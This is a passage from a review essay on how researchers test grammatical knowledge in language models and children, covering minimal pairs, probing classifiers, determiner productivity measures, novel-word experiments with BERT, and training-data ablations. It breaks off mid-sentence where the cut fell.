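The remaining prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired. To test it, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of each English dataset and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They tried raw log probability and four scores adjusted for length, word frequency or both. None had an AUC above 0.75, although the same models got about 80 per cent of the English pairs right.

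### The missing threshold

Leivada, Dentella and Günther had already used this overlap as an objection in 2024. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, there should be some threshold that grammatical sentences exceed and ungrammatical ones do not. People can judge a sentence without comparing it with a slightly different one, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in that respect.

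No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, even in a language model that has learned the grammar perfectly. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every ungrammatical string has a probability above zero. The probabilities of all complete strings add up to at most one, and English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so for any ungrammatical string, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable. But this doesn't explain the overlap among the ordinary, fairly short sentences in the datasets, where even scores that correct for length do badly. Hu and colleagues have to explain that overlap with the other part of their theory, that some messages are far more probable than others. In Futrell's example, GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired".

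Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) developed the objection with an experiment in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, changed the end of each in four ways, and measured how much surprisal rose in eight models. The table shows the versions of "John was craving a glass of cold water".

| New ending | What is wrong with it | Rise in surprisal, compared with the ungrammatical version |
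|---|---|---|
| cold beer | Nothing; the phrase is just less frequent | Smaller in all eight models |
| water cold | Ungrammatical | — |
| cold tears | Odd thing to crave | No significant difference in seven models, larger in one |
| cold laptops | Impossible to drink | Larger in all eight models |

Leivada and colleagues predicted that the ungrammatical version would stand out if probability were a proxy for grammaticality. It didn't, and they conclude that probability differences alone cannot establish what a model represents about syntax. They compare the usual method to judging how salty food is from people's faces. If every dish in the experiment is either normal or too salty, a disgusted face will indicate too much salt, but outside the experiment it could equally indicate too much oregano.

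Leivada and colleagues are right that a low probability alone doesn't show whether a sentence is ungrammatical, silly or merely rare. But if two sentences differ only in grammaticality, and a model reliably gives the ungrammatical one a lower probability, the model can detect the difference. The minimal-pair test needs only this weaker inference. The theory of Hu and colleagues also gives no reason to expect a grammatical error to lower a sentence's probability more than an absurd message does, such as a craving for a glass of cold laptops. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that ungrammaticality has its own level of surprisal, but Hu and colleagues do not hold that idea. Leivada and colleagues also found that the models distinguished normal sentences from deviant ones fairly well. Their description of sentence probabilities as "model-internal representations" is misleading, because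 these probabilities are outputs.

The two sides also disagree about what makes a fair comparison with people. Hu and colleagues think a test should suit whatever it is testing, and say that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Leivada and her co-authors have the stronger argument if the claim is that models judge sentences as people do, because scores on pairs don't measure the ability to judge a sentence on its own. People's ability to do this doesn't matter if the claim is only that a model's outputs are sensitive to agreement.

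### Likely or grammatical?

The linguist Roni Katzir made a more general objection in 2023. People know that whether a sentence is grammatical is a separate question from how likely it is, and he considers this distinction "entirely foreign" to language models, which learn only what is likely. He supported this with prompts for which a model chose a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one (recounted in Li and Kim, 2026, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*).

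If likelihood depends partly on grammar, a model that tracks grammar separately may predict text better than one that doesn't, so the training objective alone doesn't settle whether models do this. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate representation of grammar in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probing classifier to tell intact sentences from damaged ones using the model's hidden states. On standard English tests of grammaticality, the classifier beat the model's own probabilities, and it could do so on single sentences. It did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility. On BLiMP, its scores correlated only weakly with log probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 across six models. Li and Kim, who used a simpler classifier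 on 25 models, also found that hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that related properties such as plausibility cannot fully explain.

These results make the description "entirely foreign" hard to defend. They show that something close to grammaticality can be decoded from the hidden states, which nobody could have learned from the probabilities of whole sentences. They don't show whether the networks use this information when they predict words.

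### Tests that simple models pass

Some preferences can be explained by how often words occur together. An n-gram model is little more than a table of how often short word sequences occur in a text, and it has nothing like a grammatical category. It would still prefer "cold water" to "water cold", because the first phrase is much more common. It would also prefer "The moon emerges" to "The moon emerge" if its text contained "moon emerges" more often than "moon emerge". Kodner and Gupta (2020) and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) found that simple models could pass some of the tests that researchers had taken as evidence of syntactic knowledge in neural networks.

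In a brief reply to Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, Hu and colleagues argue that loosely matched pairs can make a model look less competent than it is, because differences in message may outweigh the difference in grammar. This is a fair defence of models that fail a test, but it doesn't explain why simple models pass one.

A better defence is to use pairs that simple models should get wrong. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that looks back only one or two words must choose the verb based on "cabinet", and will tend to choose "is" instead of "are". This is why attractors such as "cabinet" are valuable. The meaningless sentences that Gulordava and colleagues used serve a similar purpose.

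A model can score well on average even if it uses a crude strategy in the hard cases. Millière describes how Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on reflexive pronouns in sentences such as "The boy promised his sisters to behave himself", where the pronoun must agree with "boy" and not with the nearer "sisters". GPT-2 performed at chance on this construction and tended to make the pronoun agree with the nearest noun. It made almost no mistakes when no other noun came between the pronoun and the noun it referred to, so it would have had an excellent score on a test made up mostly of these easier sentences.

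Researchers should therefore run an n-gram model on the same pairs and report its score, since only a language model's margin above that score is evidence that it relies on more than familiar phrases. A large margin on sentences with attractors shows that the model's outputs follow a regularity that ties the verb to its subject, even when another noun is closer. This rules out short word sequences as the whole explanation, but the model could still be an exemplar learner that stores longer stretches of text. The margin also doesn't show that the network has a single category "plural", since BERT does very well on agreement even though it encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

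### Asking for a judgement

Instead of comparing two sentences, researchers can ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues did this in 2023 with three versions of GPT-3, using 80 English sentences that covered eight grammatical phenomena. The models had low accuracy, showed a strong tendency to answer "yes", and changed their answers when the question was repeated.

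*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) re-examines the same material. When the sentences were scored as minimal pairs, the models' accuracy was at or near the maximum for everything except centre embedding (the nesting of one clause inside another), where people were also below chance at 47.1 per cent. When the models were asked the same question as the human participants, the older ones stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

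Researchers can score a minimal pair by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences. They can also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. A model can correctly give "emerges" a higher probability than "emerge" after "the moon" and still favour the wrong answer to a question about grammar. Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that such failures reflect the extra demands of the question task. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) explains that a model has to follow instructions to answer, an ability independent of grammatical knowledge. The paper also describes work by Song and colleagues, who compared both methods on the same English pairs and found that models with further training for conversation retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in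 chat.

Failure on a prompted question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. Success is also hard to interpret, because the training text of a large model includes textbooks and articles about grammar. The model might answer correctly by drawing on what linguists have written about a construction, as a person who has taken a syntax course might. Still, researchers can't always avoid prompting, because the makers of many closed models do not release their models' probabilities.

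### From ratings to hierarchical structure

In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) draws an unusually strong conclusion from prompted judgements. For decades, linguists have inferred from people's judgements that sentences have a hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Johnsen argues that if models make the same judgements, we may infer that their internal mechanisms support some form of syntactic representation, and we may describe it in the same terms.

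He wrote 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian and asked GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model with 405 billion adjustable values to rate them from 1 to 5. They covered three constructions that linguists have long used to argue for hierarchy:

- **Yes/no questions.** The question form of "The boy who is crying will go outside" moves "will" to the front, although "is" comes earlier in the sentence. A speaker has to know where the subject ends.
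- **Parasitic gaps.** In "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", nothing follows "believed in". Speakers can leave this place empty only because the place after "donate money to" is also empty, and "donate money to it" spoils the sentence.
- **Extraction from both halves of a coordination.** "Which book did John read and Mary review?" is fine, but "Which book did John read it and Mary review?" is not.

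GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for all the English questions and parasitic gaps and for 83 per cent of the English coordinations, but for only 29 per cent of the Norwegian coordinations. The figure for Norwegian questions is unclear because Johnsen reports 78 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another. The 80 sets cover three constructions in two languages, so each percentage is based on few items. Researchers disagree about how well smaller models handle parasitic gaps and coordination when tested on probabilities instead of ratings, which bears on whether grammar is innate.

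Some of the items are also too weak to support the argument. Johnsen's example of a bad question is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" This adds "had" at the front instead of moving "is" there, so a model could reject the sentence because "had" and "will go" do not fit together, or because there is one auxiliary verb too many. "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" would have been a cleaner test. The labels for parasitic gaps are inconsistent too. Johnsen first lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, then writes that such sentences should generally count as well formed. Most English speakers would surely accept this one.

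In Johnsen's data, GPT-4's ratings reproduce several contrasts that linguists explain by hierarchical structure, at least in English. He varied the vocabulary to avoid textbook sentences, so the model probably wasn't just recalling individual examples. He also says that n-gram statistics alone cannot explain the contrasts. This is plausible for dependencies that span many words, but he doesn't report how an n-gram model scores on his items.

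Inferring an internal representation from matching ratings requires much more evidence. It is an inference to the best explanation, and the study does not test whether the ratings come instead from knowledge of what linguists have written, similarity to stored examples, or cues such as a surplus auxiliary. Johnsen himself seems undecided. He warns against treating structure as something inside the model and allows that the ratings may show only "structure-sensitive performance", but later writes that the results suggest models "encode abstract syntactic structure".

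His comparison with people does support a more modest conclusion. With more and better test items, ratings could justify a claim about GPT-4's competence, in Chomsky's sense. A hierarchical grammar might then be the best available summary of its judgements, even if nobody had found anything in the network that corresponds to a noun phrase.

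## Determiners: testing whether words combine freely

A learner that has stored enough phrases can do well on many minimal pairs without having grammatical categories. Researchers who study children have faced the same problem for decades, because a two-year-old who says "the dog" may be combining two words or repeating a phrase. One way to tell is to check how freely the child combines words. Researchers have argued most about the words "a" and "the".

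### Why "a" and "the"

"A" and "the" are determiners, words that come before a noun and help show which thing the speaker means. Nearly every singular countable noun goes with both, so an adult can say "the blicket" after hearing "a blicket" just once. Linguists call this free combination of two categories productivity.

Children use the determiners "a" and "the" from about the age of two and almost never get them wrong, which makes it harder to tell what they know. Alhama, Foushee and colleagues (2024), in *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations*, contrast determiners with past tenses. A child who says "I eated that" has probably applied a rule, since adults don't say "eated". The rule for determiners has no such exceptions, so a child who knows it and a child who repeats phrases will both be correct.

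In 1986 Virginia Valian credited six two-year-olds with an adult-like determiner category, largely because they put determiners in the right places. Julian Pine and Helen Martindale objected in 1996 that a child could do this with much less knowledge. *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?* (Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a child who has learned to name things with "That's a ..." and to locate them with "On the ...". This child would make no mistakes but might not know that "a" and "the" belong to the same class.

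Pine and Martindale therefore measured how many nouns appear with both words:

overlap = (nouns used with both "a" and "the") / (nouns used with either)

If a child says "a dog", "a sock", "the dog" and "the plant", one of the three nouns has appeared with both "a" and "the", so the overlap is 33 per cent. In recordings of young children, the overlap is usually between 20 and 40 per cent. Some researchers concluded from this that the children were mostly repeating phrases they had heard.

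### Why overlap is low even for professional writers

The Brown Corpus, a large collection of printed American English, has an overlap of only 25 per cent. In *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, Yang (2013) thinks it absurd to conclude from this that professional writers have a less systematic grammar than two-year-olds. He attributes low overlap to two facts about how people use words.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most common noun appears about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Many nouns therefore appear only once in a sample, so they cannot appear with both determiners. People also say "the bathroom" more than "a bathroom", but "a bath" more than "the bath". These preferences reflect what people talk about rather than a rule of grammar, but because of them even a fairly common noun may appear with only one determiner.

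Yang calculated how much overlap to expect from a speaker who combines determiners and nouns freely. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) uses a version of this calculation that requires only three numbers: the number of determiner–noun combinations in the sample (S), the number of different nouns (N) and the bias (b). The bias is the share of combinations that contain the noun's more frequent determiner. If a sample has "the bathroom" nine times, "a bathroom" once, "a bath" seven times and "the bath" three times, b is 16/20, or 0.8. In a billion-word collection of American English, b is 0.82.

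By Zipf's law, the noun of rank r has a probability of

p = 1 / (r × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N))

and the probability that it appears with both determiners is

E = 1 − (1 − bp)^S − (1 − (1 − b)p)^S + (1 − p)^S

The first term subtracted is the probability that the noun never appears with its more common determiner, and the second is the probability that it never appears with the other one. Both include the probability that the noun never appears at all, so the formula adds that back once. The average of E over all N nouns is the expected overlap.

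For example, a girl called Gail used 316 nouns in 863 combinations, with a bias of 0.868. The formula predicts that her tenth most common noun will appear about 14 times and have an 83 per cent chance of appearing with both determiners. Her hundredth most common noun will appear once or twice and have an 11 per cent chance of appearing with both. Her expected overlap was 0.148, and her actual overlap was 0.193.

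Yang compared expected and actual overlap in nine samples of early child speech and in the Brown Corpus. The concordance between the two was 0.977, where 1 means identical values. He also simulated children who only repeat phrases, by drawing determiner–noun pairs at random from 1.1 million adult utterances to children. These simulated children had less overlap than the real child in every sample. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language, also had less overlap in his sign combinations than free combination would produce.

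### The dispute over children

Pine and colleagues agree that sample size and word frequency matter, but they think Yang's method can hide a real difference. They criticise a 2010 version of his analysis for using recordings that covered 27 months on average and, for two children, continued past the age of five. A child who showed little productivity at first but more later could easily look productive overall. They also point out that adults use many rare nouns that children don't, which lowers adults' overlap. In their data, mothers had an average overlap of 0.68 on nouns that their children also used but only 0.35 on other nouns.

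To make a fairer comparison, Pine and colleagues used the Manchester Corpus, recordings of 12 British children aged two to three with their mothers. They compared each child with the mother on the same nouns and the same number of uses of each noun. At five stages of development, the children's average overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.34 and the mothers' from 0.45 to 0.49. In a separate comparison on a fixed set of nouns, the children's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.50 over time while their mothers' stayed at 0.51. They conclude that children acquire an adult-like determiner category gradually.

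These differences are large, but the comparison may favour the mothers. A child's few uses of "dog" at one stage may come from a single conversation about one dog, in which the child would naturally use "the" repeatedly. In the five-stage comparison, the mother's uses were sampled at random from a whole year of recordings, so they probably covered more situations. She would then have more overlap even if she and her child had the same grammar. A wider range of situations could also explain part of the children's later rise, because the second period was longer, although the mothers' scores did not rise with it.

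In *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category in children's early speech* (2017), Meylan, Frank and colleagues tried to separate what children know about each noun from what they know about nouns in general. Their statistical model treats each noun as a weighted coin that lands on "the" or "a". The weighting for "dog" depends partly on how often the child has heard "the dog" and "a dog", and partly on a tendency that all nouns share. The strength of this shared tendency, ν, is their measure of productivity. At ν = 0 the child knows only what it has heard about each noun, and as ν approaches infinity the child treats all nouns identically.

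For 16 of the 27 children, the recordings were too sparse for a usable estimate. Only one child showed a clear increase in productivity, but this child's recordings were by far the densest, covering nearly 70 per cent of waking hours between 9 and 25 months. The child's productivity was low at first and rose rapidly from around 24 months. Meylan and colleagues think this supports the view that children build categories from experience, though faster than some defenders of that view had supposed.

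Adults don't treat all nouns identically either, which makes ν hard to interpret. Someone with a perfect command of determiners will still say "the bathroom" more often than "a bathroom". In several older children ν fell, which Meylan and colleagues explain as a retreat from earlier overgeneralisations such as "a sky". That may be right, but then a lower ν can indicate more adult-like speech, so ν is not a straightforward measure of whether a child has the category.

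Yang compares children with a theoretical speaker, Pine and colleagues compare them with their mothers, and Meylan and colleagues compare them with what they have heard. I doubt overlap alone can show which baseline is right.

 

### Language models as speakers

With a language model, researchers can know everything the learner has read. In *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Phillips and Hodas applied the overlap measure to a neural network that learned to reproduce sentences adults had said to children. Alhama and colleagues later trained a small transformer on speech from the parents of 64 children, then hid the determiners in the children's sentences and had the model fill them in. Some of its choices produced determiner–noun pairs absent from its training text, although nobody had built categories into it. This is good evidence that a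 regularity in the model's outputs extends to new combinations. However, an exemplar learner might do the same by treating "pineapple" like similar nouns it has stored.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested 45 models, many of them from BabyLM, a project to train models on amounts of text closer to what children hear. They found each place in the Manchester Corpus where a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun. They gave each model the preceding conversation and the rest of the child's sentence, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "the".

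From these probabilities they calculated the overlap the model would have on average if it chose a determiner at each place. For a noun that the child used k times, it is

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) − ((1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k))

where each p is the probability of "the" at one of those places. Suppose a child used a noun three times and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 each time. The probability of "the" all three times is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability of "a" all three times is 0.2³ = 0.008. The noun's expected overlap is therefore 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.48. For a noun that the child used once it is always 0. Vázquez Martínez and Yang averaged these values over all the nouns and compared the result with Yang's formula, using the model's own bias.

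They also measured how often speakers change determiners between turns of a conversation. If a mother says "I'll make you a gate", her child may keep the "a" and reply "Found a gate". But after "Have you ever had an itch?", the child may switch to "the" and say "That's the itch over there". Either determiner would be grammatical in both replies, but usually only one suits the conversation. Adults talking to each other switched in 21.5 per cent of such cases, while a program that chose at random would switch about half the time.

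| Speaker or model | Training text | Overlap | Overlap expected from free combination | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | — | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.226 |
| Mothers | — | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 100 million words | 0.314 | 0.287 | 0.225 |
| roberta-base | 30 billion words | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.239 |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion tokens | 0.349 | 0.305 | 0.252 |
| babyllama-10m-2024 | 10 million words | 0.327 | 0.296 | 0.257 |
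| ltgbert-10m-2024 | 10 million words | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.433 |
| BabyBERTa-2 | 5 million words | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.497 |

A model passed the overlap test if its overlap did not differ significantly from the expected value across the 12 children. Thirty models passed, but only ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base also matched the adult switching rate. Both were trained on far more than the 10 to 20 million words that Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate these children had heard. Two models trained on 10 million words had switching rates of about 0.43, which suggests that they chose determiners with little regard to the conversation. Other models trained on the same amount of text did much better. For example, babyllama-10m-2024 failed with a rate of 0.257, not far above roberta-base's passing rate of 0.239.

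### What a pass is worth

Vázquez Martínez and Yang point out that four of the thirty passes are meaningless. BabyBERTa-2 and three other models chose "a" almost every time, so they had almost no overlap. They passed because the formula also predicts almost no overlap when bias is close to 1.

The remaining passes are also weaker evidence than they look. A program that chose "the" 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the noun or the conversation, would nearly match the process that the formula describes, so its overlap should be close to the expected value. One tested model, a small version of RoBERTa trained on a million words, came fairly close to behaving this way. It passed with an overlap of 0.300 against an expected 0.284, although its switching rate was 0.476.

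The test also does not rule out memorised pairs when the learner has been trained on billions of words. Yang's simulated phrase-repeaters produced too little overlap because many nouns in their limited input had appeared with only one determiner. A model trained on 30 billion words has probably encountered almost every noun in a toddler's vocabulary with both determiners. It could produce plenty of overlap from a table of those pairs and their frequencies, without any general category of nouns.

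Every model that failed the overlap test, including GPT-2, had more overlap than expected. Researchers originally suspected that children memorise phrases because the children's speech had too little overlap, so these failures are hardly evidence of memorisation.

A non-significant difference can mean that two numbers are close or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart. For the children, the published figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap that runs from roughly 2 percentage points below the expected overlap to 4 above, so the average is fairly close. But individual gaps were much larger and partly cancelled out in the average. Carl's overlap was 0.386 against an expected 0.494, while Nicole's was 0.210 against 0.152. One mother's overlap was 0.282 against an expected 0.417, and since nobody doubts that she has a determiner category, the formula must be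 rather imprecise for individual speakers. A better test would set in advance the largest gap that counts as agreement, then check whether the actual gap is smaller.

Switching rates help to expose models that choose determiners at random, but a model could switch at the right rate in the wrong places. Both ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base evidently use the context, because the determiner they rated more probable matched the child's choice 87 and 85 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 58 per cent for models that always chose "a". But knowing when a listener can identify "the dog" is different from knowing that "dog" is a noun, so a model could have both the determiner and noun categories and still fail the switching test.

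Work on German articles gives a further reason not to infer categories from correct choices. The German for "the" depends on the noun's gender and case (its role in the sentence), and one form can serve several combinations. "Der", for example, goes with masculine subjects and with feminine nouns in the dative. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) developed a method for changing a model's internal values so that it would swap one article for another in a single combination of gender and case. They trained the method to leave other combinations alone, but its changes often affected them too, and changes aimed at different combinations involved many of the same neurons. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. This isn't decisive, because even a model with a strict rule might use some of the same neurons whenever it produces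 "der".

Vázquez Martínez and Yang acknowledge several limits. Their formula works only for a category with two members, so it cannot cover "this" and "that". It also assumes that every member of one category combines with every member of the other, which is not true of many verbs and the constructions they appear in. Many of the models had probably been trained on the Manchester Corpus, although the two that passed both tests had not. Because a single run through all 45 models took about two weeks, they tested none with a billion or more parameters. Llama 3.1 70B is about 200 times the size of the largest model they tested, so their results are weak evidence of what large models can do.

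### Different routes to the same determiners

Two learners can end up using determiners in similar proportions after learning them differently. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, compared four children with Pythia-70m, a small model with published copies from many points in its training. They gave 15 of these copies the same 100 lines of a parent's speech and had each one continue the text. They counted how often the children and the model used "the", used "a" or left out a required determiner.

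The children first used "a" more than "the", while every determiner in the earliest model output was "the". Both ended up using the two words about equally. La Fiandra and colleagues suggest that the model started with "the" because it is about twice as common as "a" in English. They suggest that young children may find "the" harder because it requires them to understand which object is uniquely identifiable. The researchers see this difference as evidence that models and children learn in different ways.

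That conclusion is plausible, but the model's starting point is weak evidence for it. After the line "okay here you go", the earliest copy produced "and the" followed by a long run of "the". It never used either determiner appropriately, so its preference for "the" did not yet concern noun phrases. The program always picked the most probable next token, so even a slight lead for "the" could have produced a share of 100 per cent. La Fiandra and colleagues recognise this problem and note that they did not examine the model's probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of "a" and "the" before nouns at each point in training would better show which the model learns first.

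## New words and primed structures: behavioural tests of generalisation

The training data of large models probably contains every common noun with both "a" and "the", so researchers who want to test generalisation often invent a word. They can also give a model one sentence and measure whether that sentence raises the probability of a second one with the same structure but different words.

### From wugs to chatbots

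Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed children a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and had them finish the sentence "There are two ...". A child who says "witches" may have memorised that plural, but can't have memorised "gutches", the plural of another invented bird's name, because nobody uses the word. Berko took such answers as evidence that children know a rule, even if unconsciously.

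However, a child could produce "gutches" without a rule, by analogy with a stored rhyming word such as "crutches". Testing with an invented word rules out recall of that exact form, but not analogy with similar stored forms.

Mahowald and colleagues consider new words a particularly strict test of abstraction in language models, and say that models often use them appropriately. But an invented word is seldom as new to a model as it is to a child. "Wug" appears in many linguistics texts, and a model divides any unfamiliar spelling into tokens it has seen in training, which can reveal the answer. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) tested how many training sentences containing an invented noun a model needs. Even without any such sentences, the models mostly scored above 80 or 90 per cent, probably because a final "s" marked the plural nouns.

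Chat models have taken versions of Berko's test in several languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that a language's number of speakers predicts accuracy better than its grammatical complexity does. Languages with more speakers usually have more text online, so the amount of training text is a likely reason. More training text would help both a rule learner and an exemplar learner.

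### Teaching BERT a word

Kim and Smolensky, in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), avoided familiar spellings by using tokens that have no spelling. BERT, which fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word, has about a thousand spare tokens in its vocabulary. They never occur in its training text, and their starting vectors are random numbers. The experiment, with "blick" and "dax" standing for two of these tokens, goes as follows:

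1. BERT gets one sentence for each new word, such as "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group". The first marks "blick" as a noun and the second marks "dax" as a verb.
2. Kim and Smolensky train BERT to fill in the new words in these two sentences. Training may change only the starting vectors of "blick" and "dax", and everything else in the network stays fixed.
3. BERT then gets new sentences with a blank, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". It is correct if it gives "dax" a higher probability than "blick" here, and the reverse where a noun belongs.

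Training changes only the new words' vectors and leaves the rest of BERT fixed, so it can't teach the network anything about nouns or verbs in general. Whatever makes the network treat a word with one of those vectors as a noun must have been there before training.

Accuracy was above chance for every pair of categories, ranging from 67 per cent for nouns and adverbs to 88 per cent for nouns and verbs. But BERT needed an average of 51 passes through the two sentences, with unusually large adjustments each time, whereas an English speaker can often classify a new word after hearing it once. Kim and Smolensky chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on similar test sentences, which probably inflated the results a little.

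They point out that success does not prove abstraction. The vector for "blick" might end up close to the vector for a single known noun, and BERT would then use "blick" correctly by treating it like that noun. They suggest checking whether a whole region of vectors works equally well.

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, ran a version of this check. They reduced BERT's word vectors to two dimensions and marked the positions of 500 unambiguous members of each category. As BERT learned a new word, the word's vector moved towards the known members of its category. Then, instead of training BERT on new words, they picked random points in the area occupied by a category such as nouns, converted the points back into full vectors and assigned these to new words.

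| Categories to tell apart | Accuracy after a two-sentence lesson (Kim and Smolensky) | Accuracy after placement among known words (Misra and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88% | 81% |
| Noun, adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Noun, adverb | 67% | 89% |
| Verb, adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Verb, adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Adjective, adverb | 71% | 93% |

The two pairs that BERT learned worst from sentences were the two it handled best after placement. This comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, but it suggests that the low scores had more to do with how BERT was taught than with BERT lacking the distinctions.

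Misra and Kim went beyond a purely behavioural test by setting the vectors directly. They showed that a vector in the right area is often enough to make BERT treat a word as a noun, and they describe this as abstraction that arises from stored examples in compressed form. This result doesn't show whether BERT stores a word's category separately from the word, since known nouns would also occupy their own area if they merely resembled one another.

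### The verb "to blork"

Knowing a category also involves knowing how sentences relate to each other. For example, a noun that fits "kids hit the ___" also fits "the ___ was hit by kids". In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) distinguish knowing this relation for one particular verb from knowing that it holds for verbs in general.

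To test what models know about particular verbs, researchers taught BERT and two related models the nouns "thax" and "gorx" from twelve sentences such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door" and "I sprayed the paint onto the gorx". They then tested the models on these nouns in 78 structures, including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?". The models put the right noun in the right place 81 to 89 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower when the two nouns came in a different order from the one in the training sentences.

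The learned vectors indicate how the models did this. The vector for "thax" had become similar to those of words for substances, such as "paint", and the vector for "gorx" to those of words for countable things, such as "door". A model that has separately learned where words like "paint" go in each structure would therefore succeed even if it has not learned how the structures are related.

Wilson and colleagues removed this shortcut by inventing a verb, "blorked", and arbitrarily assigning it six nouns as possible subjects and six others as possible objects. The models had shown no clear tendency to put any of these nouns in one position or the other. The training data were 288 active sentences such as "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]". The models could not learn even these when only the new verb's vector was changed, so Wilson and colleagues trained the whole network, with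 a penalty for changing its predictions on ordinary text. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave a noun a higher probability in its proper position than in the other, so chance was 50 per cent.

| Model | Lesson | Active, blorker first | Active, thing blorked first | Passive, blorker first | Passive, thing blorked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 76% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
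| DistilBERT | 89% | 75% | 49% | 52% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 79% | 67% | 54% | 45% | 40% |
| Five retrained BERTs | 76–85% | 64–80% | 50–65% | 41–53% | 21–44% |

The models handled new sentences in which the blorker came before the verb and the thing blorked came after it. But in ordinary passives such as "The clock was blorked by the player", most did worse than chance, because they still put blorkers before the verb. They had apparently learned a word order rather than how the structures are related.

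The models may have failed on passives because they treated "blork" as one of the English verbs that have no passive, such as "cost" (nobody says "five dollars are cost by the ticket"). Wilson and colleagues checked this explanation and could not exclude it. But it covers only part of the failure, because even "cost" allows questions such as "What did the ticket cost?", and the models were mostly near chance on active sentences with the object first. Wilson and colleagues didn't test people, though they think it clear that players of a video game who had learned to blork mushrooms would accept "The mushroom was blorked".

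A learner could classify "blork" correctly and still not know how actives relate to passives, so the failure does not show that these models lack a verb category. The models are also small and old, so their failure is weak evidence about today's models.

In later work, Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, taught models new dative verbs in one structure and tested the models on those verbs in the other. For example, a learner who saw "She pilked the ball to me" might then accept "She pilked me the ball". The simulations led them to hypothesise that how readily children extend a verb depends on how the order of the participants in the example matches their prominence in the conversation. If so, the examples may contribute as much as the learner does to a failure to extend a word.

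### Removing a construction from the training text

Researchers can also remove something from the text before training, rather than add a new word to a trained model. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 such phrases in a collection of 100 million words, an amount a person might plausibly encounter. They trained transformers on the full text and on a version without these phrases, repeating other text to keep the length the same.

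The test compared a correct phrase, such as "a whopping ninety pages", with four damaged versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the others left out the article, the adjective or the number. The score for a phrase was

(1 / length) × log( P(phrase given the preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone) )

so common words gave a phrase no advantage. A model was right only if the correct phrase beat all four rivals.

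Models trained on the full text were right about 70 per cent of the time, and models that had never seen the construction were right 47 per cent of the time. Both scores are well above chance, for which 20 per cent is a fairer figure than the 6.25 per cent Misra and Mahowald give. Their figure treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses, but all four involve the same correct phrase, which would beat its four rivals one time in five if the scores were random. N-gram models that used two or four words at a time scored zero.

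The search could have missed a few phrases, so Misra and Mahowald tested how much those would matter. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version, such as "a ninety whopping pages", and the models barely got better at the scrambled order. In another test they replaced all the phrases with the order "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models scored 37 per cent on this order but about 43 per cent on the correct English order, which they had not seen, so something else in English must have been helping them.

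To find out what, they removed other phrases as well:

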